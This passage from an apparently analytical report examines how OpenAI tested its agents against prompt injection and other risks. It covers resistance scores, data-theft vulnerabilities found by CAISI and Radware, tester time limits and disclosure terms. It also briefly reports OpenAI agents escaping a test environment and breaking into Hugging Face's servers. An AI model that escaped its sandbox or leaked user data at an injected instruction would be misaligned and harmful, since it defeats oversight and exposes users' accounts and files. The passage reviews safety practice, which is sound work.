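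OpenAI later draws a stronger conclusion from the study than it can support. OpenAI says one remaining risk is that a user could collect harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions and combine them. It considers this risk low because novices in the study "were unable to gain significant uplift". But the threat it describes involves an attacker using the model for weeks or months, and a one-hour quiz can't show what someone would learn in that time.

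### Prompt injection

OpenAI says that "several organizations focused on cybersecurity testing" tested the agent for prompt injection alongside its own staff, who concentrated on attacks that could steal data. It doesn't name the organizations or give the number of testers, their hours or how many faults they found. It says that details of attacks and fixes could guide future attackers.

That is a good reason to withhold the attacks but not the counts. In the GPT-5 card the following month, OpenAI gave counts without explaining how to repeat the attacks. It reported that two outside groups had spent two weeks on prompt injection and made 47 reports, ten of them notable. A more likely reason for the difference within the July card is that the Preparedness Framework covers biological risk but not prompt injection as such. OpenAI had promised to publish information about its safeguards against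 biological risk, but not about those against prompt injection.

The card gives scores for the model, some based on scenarios from red teaming. The table shows how often each model resisted an attack in the visual browser.

| Type of attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 | Operator with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
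| Making the agent fetch data and leak it | 67% | 75% | 58% |

ChatGPT agent was better at ignoring stray instructions than the o3 version of Operator, which OpenAI had released in May, but it did worse on both tests of data theft and failed the harder one a third of the time. Data theft is the more worrying kind of attack because ChatGPT agent could reach a user's email and files through connectors. It also refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money, less often than Operator did (89% compared with 98%).

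These scores are for the model alone. The product had further defences, some of them new since Operator. OpenAI limited what the terminal could download and turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker couldn't steal from it. The card gives no score for how often an injection gets past both the model and these defences and, unlike Operator's card, gives none for the prompt injection monitors. Readers therefore can't tell whether the full product stopped nearly all or only most of the attacks that succeeded against the model. CAISI, which had early access, later found two security vulnerabilities in the released product.

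### How others described the testing

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the biological work. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran commended OpenAI for acting before it had proof of danger, and for its detailed system card and "extensive external red teaming". Teran also asked how well the protections would withstand jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could stop a malicious user. The praise is deserved for biology, but Teran doesn't discuss the testing for prompt injection, for which the card deserves much less praise.

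The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a reference database hosted by MIT, lists only SecureBio under third-party testing. It omits UK AISI, FAR.AI and the other testers.

VentureBeat made more serious mistakes in an article published the day after launch. It described the red team as "16 PhD security researchers who were given 40 hours". The 16 had biosafety-relevant PhDs, as the article says further down, and FAR.AI was the group that had 40 hours. The article also credited this team with the seven universal attacks that UK AISI had found, and counted prompt injections among the 110 submissions, which came from a biology campaign. It compared ChatGPT agent's prompt injection scores only with those of the older, GPT-4o version of Operator. Every score improved on that comparison, so readers wouldn't have learned that protection against data theft had got worse since May.

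## Whether outside testing kept pace with release

CAISI's work on ChatGPT agent is the clearest case of outside testers finding a serious fault after one of OpenAI's agents had launched. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built, and it later attacked the released product and found two new vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), these could in some circumstances have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could use in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

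CAISI's team first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Only later did it find that the flaws were dangerous when combined with an attack that hijacks the agent. Part of the weakness was in ordinary software, so a test of the model alone, like those behind the system card's prompt injection scores, couldn't have found it.

Paying customers already had ChatGPT agent when CAISI found the flaws, which critics can cite as evidence that OpenAI releases agents too quickly. OpenAI can answer that testing continued after launch and led to a fix in a day. Customers were probably exposed only briefly, since the product launched on July 17 and OpenAI dates the collaboration to that month, but OpenAI doesn't give the day CAISI reported the flaws. It also doesn't say whether it looked for signs that someone else had exploited them.

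Testing after launch protects users only if friendly testers find a flaw before attackers do. Early access probably helped CAISI find flaws sooner, because it already knew the system when it began attacking the released version. But OpenAI doesn't explain why that attack had to wait until after release. If OpenAI had held the finished product back for two weeks, CAISI might have found the same flaws before any customer used it.

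Almost all of these details come from OpenAI. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short statement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms the collaboration and refers readers to OpenAI's post for a description of the improvements. NIST evidently accepts OpenAI's account but adds no dates or findings of its own.

### Flaws that independent researchers reported

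Researchers with no special access also found serious flaws. On 18 June 2025, the security company Radware (2025) told OpenAI about one in deep research, which had launched four and a half months earlier. The flaw could have let attackers steal data from Gmail accounts linked to ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). Victims wouldn't have had to click on anything and would have seen no sign of the theft. Radware told The Record that it hadn't seen anyone exploit the flaw. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September.

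The fix may therefore have taken up to seven weeks, compared with one business day for the flaws CAISI reported. Some of the difference may be because Radware submitted its report through OpenAI's public bug bounty programme, while CAISI was working with the company directly. The flaw Radware reported may also have been harder to fix. Between Radware's report and the announcement of the fix, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can also connect to Gmail. It is unclear whether ChatGPT agent ever had the same flaw.

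OpenAI's published prompt injection test for deep research was a poor measure of this danger, because none of its attacks tried to steal a user's data. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) described a stricter defence than deep research's limits on web addresses. Once the model has used a connector, it can read only stored copies of web pages, so it can't send live requests that might carry private data out. OpenAI may or may not have adopted this defence because of Radware's report.

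Radware found another flaw, this one in ChatGPT and deep research, and OpenAI patched it in December 2025. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the flaw involved newer features such as memory and connectors. This incident database entry also says that data theft had already occurred, but its text is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of actual theft. OpenAI had turned memory off for ChatGPT agent at launch to prevent this kind of theft. The case is also an example of a limit that OpenAI's own white paper had acknowledged, which is that testers can't examine features a company adds after they finish.

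By the end of 2025, OpenAI was openly saying that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It had turned to automated red teaming for the agent in its Atlas browser, using a system trained by reinforcement learning to look for new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents this as a way to find and patch faults before criminals use them. Automated testing can run all year, unlike a panel of experts. But it can't replace outside evidence, because OpenAI runs the tests and decides what to publish.

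OpenAI expressed a similar view about its models' own behaviour in a 2026 post on models that work alone for long periods. It wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that developers must combine testing before release with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. This is a good argument for testing after launch but a much weaker one for shortening the tests before it, because a user can't take back an email or a payment once an agent has sent it.

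### How much time testers had

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the report on 11 April. The Financial Times report concerned OpenAI's models in general, and o3 in particular, so it is not evidence about how Operator or deep research were tested as products.

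Some testers had less than a week for testing, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester said this was the time to be more cautious and called the change "reckless". According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to see how much they could help with misuse such as biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only with older, weaker models. The article also says that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which could differ from the model it released. Outsource Accelerator quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff calling that "bad practice".

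OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. It said no common standard required the specially trained versions. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

METR, which tested o3 before release, gave some support on the record to the complaint about time. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" with only simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. METR also said that testing capabilities before deployment isn't enough by itself to manage the risks.

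In reply to a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints. How much that helped depends on when the final candidates arrived, because a tester who gets one a few days before launch can do little more than repeat earlier tests.

The report still has some relevance to the agents, because OpenAI put a version of o3 into Operator that May. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI disclosed that some outside testers had more than a few days. UK AISI began about two months before launch and FAR.AI had two weeks, though the invited biosafety experts spent only a few hours each. OpenAI published neither dates nor hours for the outside testing of Operator and deep research, so outsiders can't check whether the pressure the Financial Times described affected that testing too.

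### How OpenAI compares with other developers

OpenAI discloses more about outside testing than most companies that sell agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using information available by 31 December 2025, and recorded 45 facts about each. Developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

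The paper found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and no published results of internal safety tests for 25. It counted third-party testing as documented for only three: OpenAI's ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's Claude. It doesn't explain how it classed the remaining four. One of them may be HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents. An outside firm had tested Breeze's security, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

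ChatGPT agent also has its own system card, whereas most developers of chat-based agents rely on documents about the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues count four agents with such a card in some passages and two in another. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, asks its user for approval less often than ChatGPT agent does. They found no agent-specific third-party testing or safety evaluation of Comet, although security researchers had found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in it during 2025.

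OpenAI's record varies by product. The Index also covers its Atlas browser and AgentKit, which customers use to build agents. Neither is among the three with documented third-party testing. Atlas can act while the user is logged in to other sites, so outside testing matters at least as much for it as for ChatGPT agent.

These counts cover only what companies publish. The researchers didn't test the agents themselves, and a company could do a lot of testing without disclosing it. They also missed some public information, since their entry for ChatGPT agent names only one of its outside testing groups. This probably didn't affect the totals, because the agent still counted as having third-party testing. Even if they overlooked published testing for a few other agents, most agents would still have none.

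Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that governments may need to require more. Their evidence for the first point is strong, but it is harder to say whether a legal requirement would produce better testing or only longer documents. Another approach is for outsiders to test several companies' products under the same conditions. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one such effort, in which CAISI worked with the security company Gray Swan and others on a contest to develop new attacks.

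### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) says that some outside assessors run their own evaluations, while others review the company's methods or try out a model in their field of expertise. It treats red teaming, in which testers try to break particular safeguards, as a separate activity. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models it intends to release. It gives deeper access when an evaluation needs it, and for GPT-5 it let several organisations read the model's reasoning.

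According to the post, before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI also asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst misuse. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The same practice would have improved the agents' system cards, and Operator's card contains nothing comparable.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, although some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a firm that hopes for more work from OpenAI still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

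The rules on publication restrict testers more. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and check facts, but the contract language it quotes requires written approval and doesn't limit the reasons for refusing it. Under the same excerpt, anything an unreleased model produces is confidential. OpenAI does give permission, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after its review.

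Another, less restrictive excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly released versions from the confidentiality rules and lets most other restrictions expire after two years. Under these terms, researchers are freest to publish once a product has been released, when their findings can no longer affect the decision to launch it. The post doesn't guarantee assessors a minimum amount of time, and OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing how long they had, which version they tested or which of their findings it left unresolved.

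Outside testing has also become harder to run safely. After Irregular's test environment accidentally gave models internet access, OpenAI described steps to let independent labs continue testing "rigorously and safely". Tighter controls are reasonable for models that can break into real systems, but they also make outside testing more expensive, which could leave the work to a few well-funded organisations.

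### What later system cards disclose

OpenAI's reporting on prompt injection improved with the GPT-5 card, which included the kind of counts missing from the July card.

GPT-5.4 Thinking can operate a computer, as Operator did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) states that the company's two prompt injection tests use portions of the data on which it trained the model, and so don't measure how well the model would resist new attacks. Operator's card had left open whether its own test measured this. Outside testing is therefore more important, since testers who haven't seen the training data can try new attacks.

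The same card introduced a harder jailbreak test, based on red teaming exercises, in which a simulated attacker adapts during a conversation. Such a test preserves what earlier testers learned but can't show what new testers would find.

GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's post about preparing the model. In Astra's system card, OpenAI attributes its confidence partly to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", and it repeats the phrase in its safety overview. Readers can learn from this that outsiders took part, but not how much of the work they did or whether they tested the final version. The phase table in the GPT-4o system card, from two years earlier, was much more informative on those points.

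### The dismissals of October 2026

Outside evaluators depend on a company's staff to explain its systems and share evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised doubts about how freely its staff could help them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

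A week later, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company had fired him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

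OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the firings as part of a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. This framing fits the researchers' account better than OpenAI's, but public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

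The dismissals could affect outside testing even if OpenAI's account is correct. A company has to protect some information, but employees who aren't sure what they may share will probably tell evaluators less than they are allowed to. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company. Chan notes that METR had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the investigation did reach the public.
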